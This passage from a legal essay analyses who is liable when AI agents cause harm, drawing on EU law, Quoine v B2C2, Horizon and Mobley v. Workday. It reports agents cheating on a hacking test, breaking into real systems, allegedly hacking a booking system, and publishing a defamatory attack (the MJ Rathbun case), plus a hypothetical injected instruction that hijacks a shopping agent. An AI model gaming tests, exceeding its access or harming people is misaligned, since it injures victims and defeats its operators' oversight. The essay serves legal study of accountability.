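Hugging Face could not have used it either, since it is a company. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. Developers will probably use this defence often, because they can't fully predict how their models behave.

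In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered more kinds of loss. It would have applied to fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals. A claimant would have had to show that the defendant had breached a duty of care, that the breach had probably influenced what the AI system did, and that the system's output had caused the damage. The court would then have presumed that the breach led to the output.

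That would have spared claimants from explaining how a model works internally, which is often the hardest part, but they would still have had to find out whose model it was. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year. European claimants with purely financial losses therefore still depend on national law.

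### Dispositions, updates and money

Only C can change how its model tends to behave when a task goes badly. OpenAI's investigation is unusually good evidence of how much this matters. The hacking test had 898 problems, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with each other. Few of the agents gave up, and many looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced it. A customer who bought such a model could not have seen this in advance or trained it out.

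This behaviour also happens outside laboratories. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) mentions an Australian whose agent, asked to get him into a full fitness class, allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. He and Alice could have worded their requests more carefully, but most people wouldn't think to tell an assistant not to commit a crime.

Anthropic's incidents give some reason to think that developers can improve how their models behave. The oldest model involved recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and kept attacking. The newest stopped when it worked out that its target was real, but by then it had already broken in. Anthropic warns against reading much into this, because there were only three cases and they were not a controlled comparison.

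A developer's fix can also help everyone who uses the model, and a developer that hosts the model can protect them all with one update. Suppose a fault in C's model costs each of 2,000 deployers $1,000 a year, and C could remove it for $500,000. No deployer would spend that much to save $1,000 a year, but the fix would save them $2 million a year in total.

Large developers can also usually pay. OpenAI could at least consider a request for $100 million of computing resources, whereas a hobbyist with an open-source agent might struggle to replace one company's server. This is a good reason to want a developer among the defendants, but it has no bearing on whether the developer caused the harm.

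### Who gave the agent its access

The 2026 break-ins are weaker evidence against developers than they first appear, because they involved decisions that a deployer makes. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off safeguards that protect their released products, and the setup of the test environments left a way onto the internet.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model was running without its cyber safeguards and that its internet access was deliberate. Anthropic had trained the model, but the Institute was running the test, so a presumption against the developer would have identified the wrong organisation if the question was who had acted.

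A victim might still have preferred to sue Anthropic. *The Limits of Liability* (Weil, 2024) points out that many governments will be shielded from liability for AI harms and that officials respond less to financial pressure than companies do.

With ordinary commercial agents, the deployer's choices often matter more than the model. PocketOS, for example, left a powerful token within its agent's reach. C could train its model to be more cautious about deleting things, but it can't know which tokens each customer has left in which files.

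Courts could separate the two causes by looking at other customers. If 40 businesses with different settings all report that C's model turns 4 into 40, the fault is probably in the model, and it would be reasonable to make C prove otherwise. If only B's customers have the problem, B should explain it first. A single shop like D can't collect this evidence, but courts could make C disclose the complaints it has received.

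### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes its model's weights loses most of the control that justifies holding it responsible. It has no logs of what other people do with the model, and it can't update or withdraw copies they have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model to remove its refusals.

Hugging Face's investigation shows why people still want such models. Its staff first tried commercial models, whose safeguards blocked their requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own servers. Z.ai would not have known they were using it, nor would it have known if the attacker had used it. A presumption that Z.ai was behind every action by its model would be wrong in nearly every case, and Z.ai could rarely rebut it.

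The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes the simpler rule that whoever runs a model is responsible for what it does. If Google ran the Chinese model Kimi on its own hardware, Google would be liable. The rule works well when the operator is Google, but it doesn't help the victim of a burglar who runs Kimi on a rented server under a false name.

The developer's one relevant choice was to publish the weights, knowing it couldn't take them back. A legislature could require the developer to test for dangerous abilities before publication and make it liable for skipping the tests. That would hold it responsible for its own decision without treating it as a participant in the burglary.

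The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such a model into a paid product, the company can be liable for the model's defects even though the model's developer is not. The exemption clearly covers a volunteer, but it is less clear whether it covers a large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. Courts will have to decide what counts as commercial.

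### Weil's case for strict liability

The American law professor Gabriel Weil would make frontier developers pay for harm even when they had been careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares them to people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger. American law makes such people strictly liable because their activities are uncommon and can seriously harm others even when they take care.

Under the usual test, an "abnormally dangerous" activity must be uncommon and must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training frontier models easily meets the first requirement because very few companies can do it. The second is harder to meet, since a court would have to believe that the danger remains despite good precautions. The Hugging Face case is weak evidence of that because OpenAI had missed earlier warning signs. The harm was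 also to data and computer systems, not to people or buildings.

Some harms would be too large for any court to compensate. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil includes human extinction and any disaster that stops the legal system from working. He proposes awarding punitive damages in smaller cases where the developer risked something much worse. OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot", so it is the kind of case he has in mind. The damages would be difficult to set, because a jury would have to put a figure on a catastrophe that didn't happen and estimate how close it came.

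Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, has argued that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. He also thinks it is too early to rely on tort law, because norms for using AI are still forming. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) replies that blocking state rules would remove emerging forms of accountability and leave nothing in their place.

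Frazier's point about small firms has some force even if they can rebut the presumption, because they would have to pay lawyers and keep records to do so. The EU has made a small concession by letting manufacturers agree not to seek reimbursement from small software companies whose components they use, though an injured person can still sue those companies. Weil's proposal affects fewer small firms because it concerns frontier systems, which they can't afford to train.

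*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* offers a more historical reply, comparing today's advocates of AI liability with earlier generations of American tort reformers. It accepts that both groups meant well and had a point, but questions whether good intentions make good liability rules. For example, after a wave of lawsuits in the 1980s, several American manufacturers stopped making childhood vaccines, and in 1986 Congress created a fund to compensate injured children without proof of fault. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses similar funds for harm from AI agents. A fund would also help victims who never discover whose agent harmed them, which strict liability can't do.

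Weil argues, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that harms from AI are likely to be fairly concentrated and traceable to particular systems and their developers or deployers. Events in the summer of 2026 only partly support this claim. Investigators traced all the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, but they used the developers' records, and the evidence leaves out any undisclosed incidents.

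### Gaps in American law and Mobley v. Workday

According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that existing law covers agents that go wrong on their own. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three changes to the law. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds important gaps in liability for agents, especially concerning model developers.

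American courts have usually treated software as a service, which keeps it outside strict product liability, as Haykel explains. This may be changing, since in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a Character.AI chatbot to go ahead. Purely financial losses usually stay uncovered even if a court calls the software a product, and California's AB 316 only removes a defence.

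*Mobley v. Workday* shows another way to try to hold a software company liable. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday argued that it was not his employer and only supplied tools.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main discrimination claims proceed. She reasoned that the federal statutes also apply to an employer's agents. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday, whose software recommended some applicants and rejected others. She contrasted that software with spreadsheets and email programs, which have no such role in the decision. In her view, treating software decisions differently from human ones could "gut" discrimination law. In May 2025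 she provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join an age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

The "agent" in this case is Workday, the company, not its software. The ruling required no presumption about who acted, because Mobley knew whose system had handled his applications. The ruling gave him a single defendant in place of more than 100 employers, each of which might have known little about how the software ranked him.

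The reasoning depends on statutes that mention agents and on a job that employers had handed over, so it would not automatically extend to a shopping mistake or a break-in. It also fits B better than C, because B took on the task of buying Ana's chairs, much as Workday took on screening applicants, while C supplied a general model and may not know that B uses it for shopping.

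## How the presumption could be rebutted

Any presumption about AI agents will sometimes identify the wrong person, who then needs a fair way to rebut it. Suppose a legislature presumes that B is responsible for the order for 40 chairs because B's key signed it. B might prove that a thief sent the order, which should end any claim that the order was B's. Or B might accept that the order was its own and argue that C should bear the cost. Defendants have a reason to present an argument about cost as an argument about whose order it was, so a statute should specify the effect of each argument.

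### "The agent was not mine"

If D has only a name that somebody typed into the request, B has nothing to rebut, because a typed name should not support a presumption. If D claims to have B's signature, B can argue that D never checked it or checked it against the wrong key. B is then disputing the basic fact, which D has to prove.

The presumption is harder for Ana to rebut if D relies on an account record in her name but she never opened the account, because she has no login records to produce. A court should accept what an innocent person could realistically supply, such as a sworn denial, a list of the agents she does use and her card statements. B should then have to prove who opened the account, since B ran whatever identity check there was. German courts treat the holder of an internet connection in much the same way.

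This answer defeats attribution completely, and no claim survives it.

### Stolen credentials

A valid signature shows only that someone used B's key. To show that a thief used it, B could point to a login from an unknown device, or to signatures that B's own software never made. If B can prove that it withdrew the key at 9 a.m., it has a strong defense against an order signed at 3 p.m. that day. The withdrawal doesn't help with an order signed the day before, so B would have to rely only on the traces that the thief left.

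Courts should not treat a valid signature as proof that there was no theft. Banks have similarly treated correct PINs as evidence against theft in disputes over cash withdrawals.

Proof that someone stole B's key should prevent the agent's actions from being attributed to B, because the thief was using the system. It doesn't excuse B for leaving the key in a public code library. D could still sue B for carelessness but would have to prove it, and a court could reduce the damages if D had accepted a key that B had withdrawn hours earlier.

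### Control handed to someone else

B might say that it had hired the agent out to a hotel, which was running it at the time. Chicago accepted a similar answer from owners of cars on long leases and fined the lessees instead.

B should have to name the hotel and prove that the handover came before the order. The contract would help, as would records of when the hotel received its own credentials and which settings it could change. It should not be enough for B to say "one of our customers" or to name a shell company with no assets. B should also have to answer quickly, because D might be too late to sue the hotel if B waited three years to name it. British car owners already have to answer quickly when the police ask who was driving.

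The hotel may deny that it had control. D should not lose merely because two businesses blame each other, so the presumption against B should last until the court finds that the hotel did have control.

If B proves the handover, attribution should move to the hotel, but only for what the hotel controlled. Suppose the hotel chose what to buy, while B kept the power to set spending limits and update the software. The order for the chairs should then be attributed to the hotel. But if a faulty update from B makes the agent attack a supplier's server, B should still be responsible for the attack.

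### Hijacked agents

Hijacking is the hardest case because every credential is genuine. Suppose a stranger hides the text "order 40 from shop D" in a page of chair reviews, and B's agent reads it and places the order.

Arguably, this should count as theft. The stranger chose the number, and under article 7 of the UNCITRAL Model Law an action belongs to the person who "uses the system for that purpose". Ana's purpose was to buy four chairs. But the stranger never controlled her account. The agent was still shopping for Ana, and B had built it to read strangers' pages and spend money without checking back.

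UNCITRAL's guide gives some support to the view that the order remains Ana's. It lists "third-party interference", along with programming and transmission errors, among the causes of unexpected actions that article 8 covers. Article 8 applies only to actions that the law already attributes to a party, so the list implies that an action can still be attributed to a party despite interference. But the guide doesn't define interference, and a court could still treat a complete takeover of the agent as theft.

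It seems right to draw the line between deceiving an agent and taking control of it. If a con man talks D's warehouse clerk into releasing a sofa, the clerk is still D's employee. Likewise, planted instructions should not change whom the agent's actions are attributed to. Attribution should fail if the attacker seized the account or the machine and the agent stopped working for Ana altogether.

To prove a hijacking, B needs a copy of the page as the agent read it and a record of what the agent did next. The live page is poor evidence because the attacker may have deleted the instructions that hijacked the agent. A dishonest deployer could also add such instructions afterwards, so the copy needs a reliable time stamp.

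A proven hijacking can still reduce what the defendant owes. It should be a full defence to a penalty that depends on intent, and B could use it to answer a claim of carelessness if B had taken sensible precautions. It also gives B a claim against the attacker, though that claim may be worth little. If D planted the text on its own product page, D should recover nothing.

### Defective models

Suppose B accepts that its agent ordered the chairs but blames C's model for turning 4 into 40. This should not defeat attribution, because D dealt with the agent as a whole. A proven defect gives B or Ana a way to recover the money from C. It may also help B show that it took reasonable care.

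Defects that appear only occasionally are hard to prove. Suppose the model makes this mistake once in 1,000 orders. If B reruns the same request 100 times, it has about a 90% chance of seeing no mistake. B would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. It would also need the same version of the model, which C may have withdrawn. A court should therefore give little weight to a handful of clean tests, whether C or B offers them.

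### "I did not expect it"

Being surprised by what an agent did should not be enough to rebut the presumption, and under article 7 it is not. Yao describes a case from February 2026 in which a coding agent wrote and published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly let it find bugs, submit fixes, reply to people and write a blog, and did not review the post before it went out. He may well have been surprised, but he had set the agent up to publish without review, and his surprise doesn't suggest that anyone else was responsible.

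Almost everyone who uses an agent could truthfully say that its action surprised them, because people use agents to avoid choosing each step themselves. If surprise were enough to rebut the presumption, it would rarely make anyone responsible. It would also favour careless deployers. A deployer that tested its agent on 1,000 orders would know about the occasional tenfold mistake, while one that tested nothing could truthfully say the mistake was a surprise.

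UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a party using an automated system in its trade bears the risk of what the system produces. It considered a separate rule on how to judge a party's state of mind, perhaps from the system's design and the circumstances in which the party deployed it, but left the question to judges.

A defendant therefore has to prove more than that the agent's action surprised it. It might prove that the agent had abandoned its task, which requires records showing no connection between the task and the harm, or that the other side could see the mistake.

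### Article 8 of the Model Law

Article 8, the optional provision on unexpected actions, covers mistakes that the other side could see. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it stops D from relying on the order if two conditions are met:

- Ana "could not reasonably have expected the action";
- D knew, or "could reasonably be expected to have known", that Ana did not expect it.

The first condition concerns what a person in Ana's position could reasonably have expected when the agent placed the order, regardless of what Ana herself was thinking. UNCITRAL suggests looking at the nature and purpose of the contract, the type of transaction, trade usage and the parties' past dealings. Information about how the system works may also count, but may not be decisive if Ana couldn't readily understand it. During the drafting, participants described an unexpected action as one that would have led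 the party to refuse the contract, or to accept it only on fundamentally different terms.

D fails the second condition if somebody at D realised that the order was a mistake, or if a reasonable person in D's position would have.

When both conditions are met, the action is still Ana's, but D can't enforce it. Depending on the dispute, that could mean there was no contract, a particular term was not part of it, or Ana did not break it. Article 8 doesn't apply if Ana typed 40 herself, because a separate UNCITRAL convention deals with people's own typing errors.

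The guide leaves the burden of proof to local law. In many legal systems, Ana would have to prove both conditions because she is the one trying to escape the order. That would be difficult, since the best evidence of what D should have noticed is in D's own systems.

### Quoine v B2C2

The best-known judgment on mistakes between trading programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies, and B2C2 traded there using its own software. The mistake developed over six days in April 2017:

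1. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the buy and sell orders on its exchange. The program stopped placing new orders for ether, a cryptocurrency priced in bitcoin.
2. By 19 April, very few orders were left. The exchange's software concluded that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
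3. B2C2's program normally calculated its prices from other traders' orders. With too few to work from, it fell back on a price that its designer had set in advance, 10 bitcoin for one ether.
4. The programs made 13 trades at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin. The market rate was about 0.04.

The two customers were charged about 3,092 bitcoin for some 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued for breach of contract because Quoine's terms made completed orders irreversible.

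Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, one side's mistake about a term makes a contract void only if the other side actually knew of it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

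The majority looked to Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed almost all of B2C2's software. The program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so its behaviour could be traced to his choices. The judges asked whether he had written it knowing, or with reason to know, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept its offer, and whether he had meant to profit from that. They would also have counted anything that he, or whoever was running the program, learned before the trades.

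Boonen had included the fallback price partly to keep the program running when it lacked market data. The trial judge found that he had never thought there was a real possibility of anyone paying it, and the majority accepted this. The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, rather than about a term of the trades. B2C2 won its contract claim.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have allowed a court to set the trades aside if the mistake would have been obvious to a reasonable person who knew the circumstances. His test is closer to article 8, which covers what a party ought to have known. But article 8 might not have helped Quoine's customers, because the exchange's rule that completed orders were irreversible might have counted as an agreement to exclude the article.

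### Whose knowledge counts for a learned model

The majority's test looks for the programmer's reasons, and a court will find none for the quantity when the agent is built on a language model. Boonen typed the number 10 into his program, but nobody chose the number 40 for B's agent. C's engineers trained the model on a huge amount of text, B wrote general instructions, and Ana asked for four chairs.

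Suppose instead that D mistakenly lists a $500 table for $5, and a customer's agent buys 100 of them. If the customer had told the agent to look for pricing errors and buy before the shop noticed, a court could apply *Quoine* almost unchanged, treating that instruction like a line of code. The customer would also have a weak case if he had watched the first ten purchases arrive and left the agent running.

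The case is harder if the customer asked only for cheap tables, and the agent's working notes include "this price is probably an error". The notes are evidence that the error was visible, but not that any person knew about it. If the court insists on human knowledge, the customer keeps 100 tables because he left it to software to detect the error. Critics of the trial judgment in *Quoine* had worried that automated traders could become immune from the law of mistake, since they never know what contracts their programs are making.

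Article 8 mostly avoids this problem because a court can ask what a reasonable person in the customer's position would have known. But "position" is ambiguous, since a reasonable person who saw the listing would have spotted the error at once, while one who had delegated the shopping might not have looked. Courts should judge the customer by the information his agent received. Otherwise, customers could use agents to profit from mistakes that they could not exploit if they bought the goods themselves.

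### Article 8 and the 40 chairs

Ana should meet the first condition. She asked for four chairs for a kitchen and would never have agreed to buy 40. B's help pages may warn that the agent "can make mistakes", but a general warning wouldn't lead a reasonable person to expect the agent to buy ten times as many chairs as she asked for.

The second condition depends on what D could see:

| What D could see | Should D have known? |
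|---|---|
| 40 chairs for a hotel that often buys dozens | No |
| 40 chairs for a private address, from a new customer | Perhaps, if D rarely sells so many to a household |
| The same order, after D's own software flagged it as unusual | Probably |
| A delegation token with a $300 limit, attached to a $2,000 order | Yes |

It should not help D to reply that its checkout is automatic and nobody read the order. If a customer can't use its agent as an excuse for ignoring an obvious error in D's prices, D can't use its checkout as an excuse for ignoring an obvious error in an order. D would have a better chance under the majority's approach in *Quoine*, since the programmer who wrote the checkout was probably not hoping to profit from shopping agents' mistakes.

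The same fact can make one condition easier to meet and the other harder. If everyone in the furniture trade knows that agents often add a zero, D has more reason to suspect an order for 40. But if the problem is that widely known, Ana could also have expected it, and she could lose the protection of article 8 just when it would be most useful to her. Courts can reduce this problem by taking into account that shops see orders from many agents, while most consumers see only their own.

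If Ana succeeds, D can't charge her for 40 chairs. It probably can't make her buy four either, because the agent never ordered four. In practice, she could offer to buy four and return the rest, and who pays for the lorry would depend on other law.

### The records that would settle it

Nearly every answer so far depends on records, and Ana has very few of them.

| Record | What it helps to show | Who usually has it |
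|---|---|---|
| Ana's request and B's standing instructions | Whether anyone asked for 40 | B |
| Pages and messages that the agent read | Whether someone planted instructions | B, if it kept copies |
| Tool calls, with times and results | What the agent did, step by step | B and its suppliers |
| Approval screens and Ana's replies | Whether she confirmed the order | B |
| Model version and settings | Whether the model was defective | B and C |
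| Credential used, and when it was withdrawn | Whether a thief was involved | B, D and the credential's issuer |
| The order as it arrived, with any warnings | What D should have noticed | D |

A tool call is an instruction from the model to a piece of software, such as "add 40 to basket". Tool calls pass through the "harness", which Reid and colleagues describe as the program that turns a model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it. Whoever runs the harness, which is B in the chairs example, can therefore record the tool calls without understanding the model.

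Yao would make the log the main evidence in tort cases about agents. He thinks the alternatives, reconstructing what the user secretly intended or examining the neural network's internals, are dead ends. He would also make proper logging part of a developer's duty of care. The advice is sound, although a log is much better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it.

When agents from several organisations are involved, there may be no single complete log. If B's agent passed the checkout to another company's agent, B can show what it asked for and D can show what arrived, but the zero may have appeared in between.

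### When the records are missing

The consequence of a missing record should depend on who could have kept it. If B deleted its logs, or never kept any, the court should presume that they would have counted against B, as the EU's expert group proposed in 2019. B could not then claim that a page had hijacked its agent.

The same treatment would be unfair to Ana, since she can't keep records that only B can create. If a law presumes that she gave the task, it should let her demand B's records of the session, and the presumption should lapse if B doesn't produce them. D would then have a claim against B instead. Someone who runs an agent at home controls the machine but may not know that the software can keep a log, so a court should hold a missing log against him only if he deleted it after learning of the dispute.

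Keeping all logs forever would be a poor solution because they contain so much private information. It would be better to keep them for a fixed period, with a duty to preserve the relevant session as soon as anyone complains.

### The Horizon scandal

A log produced as evidence may be inaccurate, as British courts learned from Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied for Post Office branches. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches, had to account for any shortfall that Horizon showed, and many of those shortfalls did not exist. According to Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024.

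A legal presumption made those prosecutions easier. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed it on the advice of the Law Commission, as Computer Weekly recounts. Courts in England and Wales have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

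In principle, this presumption is easy to rebut. EWI, a British body for expert witnesses, explains that a defendant needs to show only that the software may not have been working, and the other side must then prove that it was. But a subpostmaster needed some evidence of a fault to show this, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error reports and technical data. She had only a screen showing that money was missing and her own word that she hadn't taken it.

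Ana could end up in the same position. A court might rely on B's log to presume that she asked for 40 chairs, and also presume that the log is right because computers usually work. She would have to rebut both presumptions with data held by B, which would have a financial interest in the log being right.

A log that is rarely wrong overall can still be wrong in many of the cases that reach court. Suppose B handles 5 million orders a year and its log is wrong about one in every 10,000, or 500 orders. If all 500 of those customers complain, along with one in 5,000 of the customers whose records are correct, B receives about 1,500 complaints. The log is wrong in a third of those complaints, even though it is right for 99.99% of all orders.

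### Reform in 2026

The British government accepts that Horizon exposed a problem with the presumption, but reform has moved slowly. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. It wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. Agent logs would be hard to classify this way, because a list of tool calls looks like a recording, but software writes every line of it, as Horizon did with its accounts.

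In March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have abolished the presumption. It would have made computer evidence admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March. The presumption stayed in place, and the amendment's supporters expected the minister to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. Baroness Kidron asked how a person accused because of a computer error could make her case "without having proper access to the system" that produced the evidence.

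The next amendments to those rules, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not address her point, because they left the parts on expert evidence and hearsay unchanged. They were made on 29 June and have mostly been in force since 5 October.

The main argument for keeping the presumption is that cases could slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device was working. The ministry has made this point, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, replied in the March debate that France, Germany and India all have stricter rules and their criminal courts still function.

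American rule-makers are considering a narrower change. Draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require a party offering AI output to show that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied, as the National Law Review explains. The committee responsible planned a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The rule would matter more for an AI system's analysis of why an agent bought 40 chairs than for a plain list of the agent's actions.

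The withdrawn British amendment is a good model for agent logs. Most orders are undisputed, and for those nobody needs to prove that the log is accurate. When Ana disputes an order, B should have to hand over the underlying records and its list of known faults before a court presumes anything from its log. If B refuses, the log should not count against her.

### What each answer should achieve

| Answer | What the defendant should show | Effect |
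|---|---|---|
| The agent was not mine | A flaw in the record that links the defendant to the agent, or a credible denial if the defendant never had access to the records | Defeats attribution |
| A thief used my credential | Signs of theft, and when the defendant discovered and reported it | Defeats attribution; the defendant may still be liable for careless security |
| Someone else had control | That person's name, and proof of a handover before the event | Moves attribution to that person, for what they controlled |
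| Planted instructions hijacked my agent | A dated copy of the instructions and the agent's next steps | Attribution stays, unless the attacker took over completely; may reduce liability or defeat a penalty |
| The model was defective | The model version, and repeated tests or similar complaints | Attribution stays; the defendant can recover from the developer |
| The other side knew it was a mistake | Facts that the other side saw or should have noticed | Attribution stays; the other side can't enforce the action |
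| I did not expect it | Surprise alone | None |

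## Agents with several principals, or none that can be found

All those answers assume the victim has found someone to accuse. In February 2026, a volunteer programmer could show almost hour by hour what an AI agent had done to him, but not whose agent it was.

### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting tool downloaded about 130 million times a month. AI tools had been flooding the project with poor code, so its maintainers required every contribution to involve a human who understood the change. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), he says that an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change, which he rejected under this policy. The agent then looked up his past work and personal information, and published an article that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

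The agent ran on OpenClaw, the assistant that Ana might have installed on her laptop. OpenClaw is free software that people run on their own computers, so no company could switch the agent off.

Nobody claimed the agent at first. In a second post, Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its article. A third post, which the AI Incident Database reprints, adds a record of the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where it submitted code. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that it was acting by itself.

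The operator then got in touch anonymously. According to Shambaugh's fourth post, also in the AI Incident Database, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went out. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator's usual reply was something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not explain why.

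The text file that set the agent's personality included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", but OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, and the operator did not know when those lines had appeared. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These are guesses, since the operator who gave the account is anonymous and has a reason to play down their part. The database's entry for the case, *Incident 1373*, lists the deployer and the model as unknown.

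### Three presumptions and no name

A presumption against the deployer would probably have placed responsibility on the right person, since MJ Rathbun's operator set the agent up, told it to blog and reply to people, and left it running. A presumption against the user would have placed it on the same person, because the operator was both deployer and user. But a court can't order the operator to pay anything without knowing who that is.

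A presumption against the developer would have identified too many developers. If the operator had used five developers' models equally often, presuming any one of those developers responsible would have been wrong four times out of five. The people who wrote OpenClaw are easier to find. *No One to Blame* (2026) points out that OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability all along the chain of framework, model and plug-in suppliers, but Shambaugh never accepted that licence, so it shouldn't bind him. He would still have to show that the people who wrote OpenClaw had done something wrong, and they had no control over the software once the operator had installed it.

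A court order was more likely than any presumption to reveal who was behind the agent. In the United States, Shambaugh could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked the court to order GitHub to hand over the account's email and IP addresses. The companies that sold access to their models may also have had payment details. Many American courts protect anonymous critics by requiring some evidence for a claim before ordering that they be identified. Shambaugh might have met this requirement for the invented facts, but calling somebody insecure is usually just an opinion.

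*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains why such searches are difficult. The service that is harmed can see the accounts and the traffic, while the model's vendor can identify the session and the customer. In the Hugging Face intrusion, nobody connected these two sets of information until the two companies' investigations converged. MJ Rathbun's operator had made this harder by using several vendors, so that each held only part of the vendor's information.

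The presumption becomes useful once a claimant has the operator's name, because the operator must then prove that somebody else was running the agent. The six days also matter, because American defamation law can hold people liable for knowingly leaving defamatory material on property they control. Shambaugh might therefore not have needed to establish who wrote the article.

### Agents that hire other agents

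MJ Rathbun was one agent with one operator, but even a single agent's action can have several sources. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to organise project materials and send out an update. If confidential files go to the wrong group, the cause might be the vague request, the agent's plan, a plug-in that fetched the wrong documents, or settings that let the agent send email at all.

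An action has more causes when agents pass work to each other. In Arbel and colleagues' home-network story, the householder only taps "Yes" when his assistant offers to speed up his internet, and later declines to see the technical details. Some cheap open-source agents look for nearby access points and consult MeshBoost, a fictional network-mapping service. Along the way, an agent logs in to the defence contractor's equipment with default passwords, which may be a federal crime. MeshBoost says it only relays its users' data, and the open-source agents have not existed for months.

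The same records are consistent with very different events. A criminal might have used one model to build a network of hijacked routers and set a trap for the householder's assistant, in which case the criminal should answer for it. Or MeshBoost's agent might have wrongly described the routers as open to the public, and another agent accepted this as true. Then perhaps only MeshBoost was careless, or nobody was. Techdirt draws a similar point from the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Amazon and Perplexity, that the challenge is working out which person did the accessing.

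People who use or build agents also have a reason to keep poor records. Arbel and colleagues point out that because these people know they risk liability, they would prefer their agents to be hard to trace, even if they have done nothing wrong.

### Who answers for a chain

Suppose B's shopping agent passes Ana's request to a search agent run by firm E, which passes the checkout to an agent run by firm F. The request was for 4 chairs when it left B and for 40 when it reached D. A legislature could choose between three rules:

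| Rule | Whom the victim must find | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The first principal answers for everything downstream | The person at the start of the chain | That person may never have heard of the later agents |
| Each principal answers for its own agent | The person whose agent went wrong | The victim must reconstruct the whole chain |
| All the principals are jointly liable, with recourse against each other | Any one of them | A business may pay for a stranger's mistake |

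The law of human agents supports holding the first principal responsible. If an agent has permission to appoint a subagent, the subagent's authorised acts bind the principal, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. The first principal can also choose a service that vets its partners.

But D would struggle to use this rule, because it can see F's agent but would have to trace the order back through E to B. If each handover leaves a usable record 80% of the time, D can trace two handovers in 64% of cases and four in 41%. For the defence contractor, by contrast, the first principal is the easiest to find, because the traffic came from the householder's network, but the householder may have understood the least.

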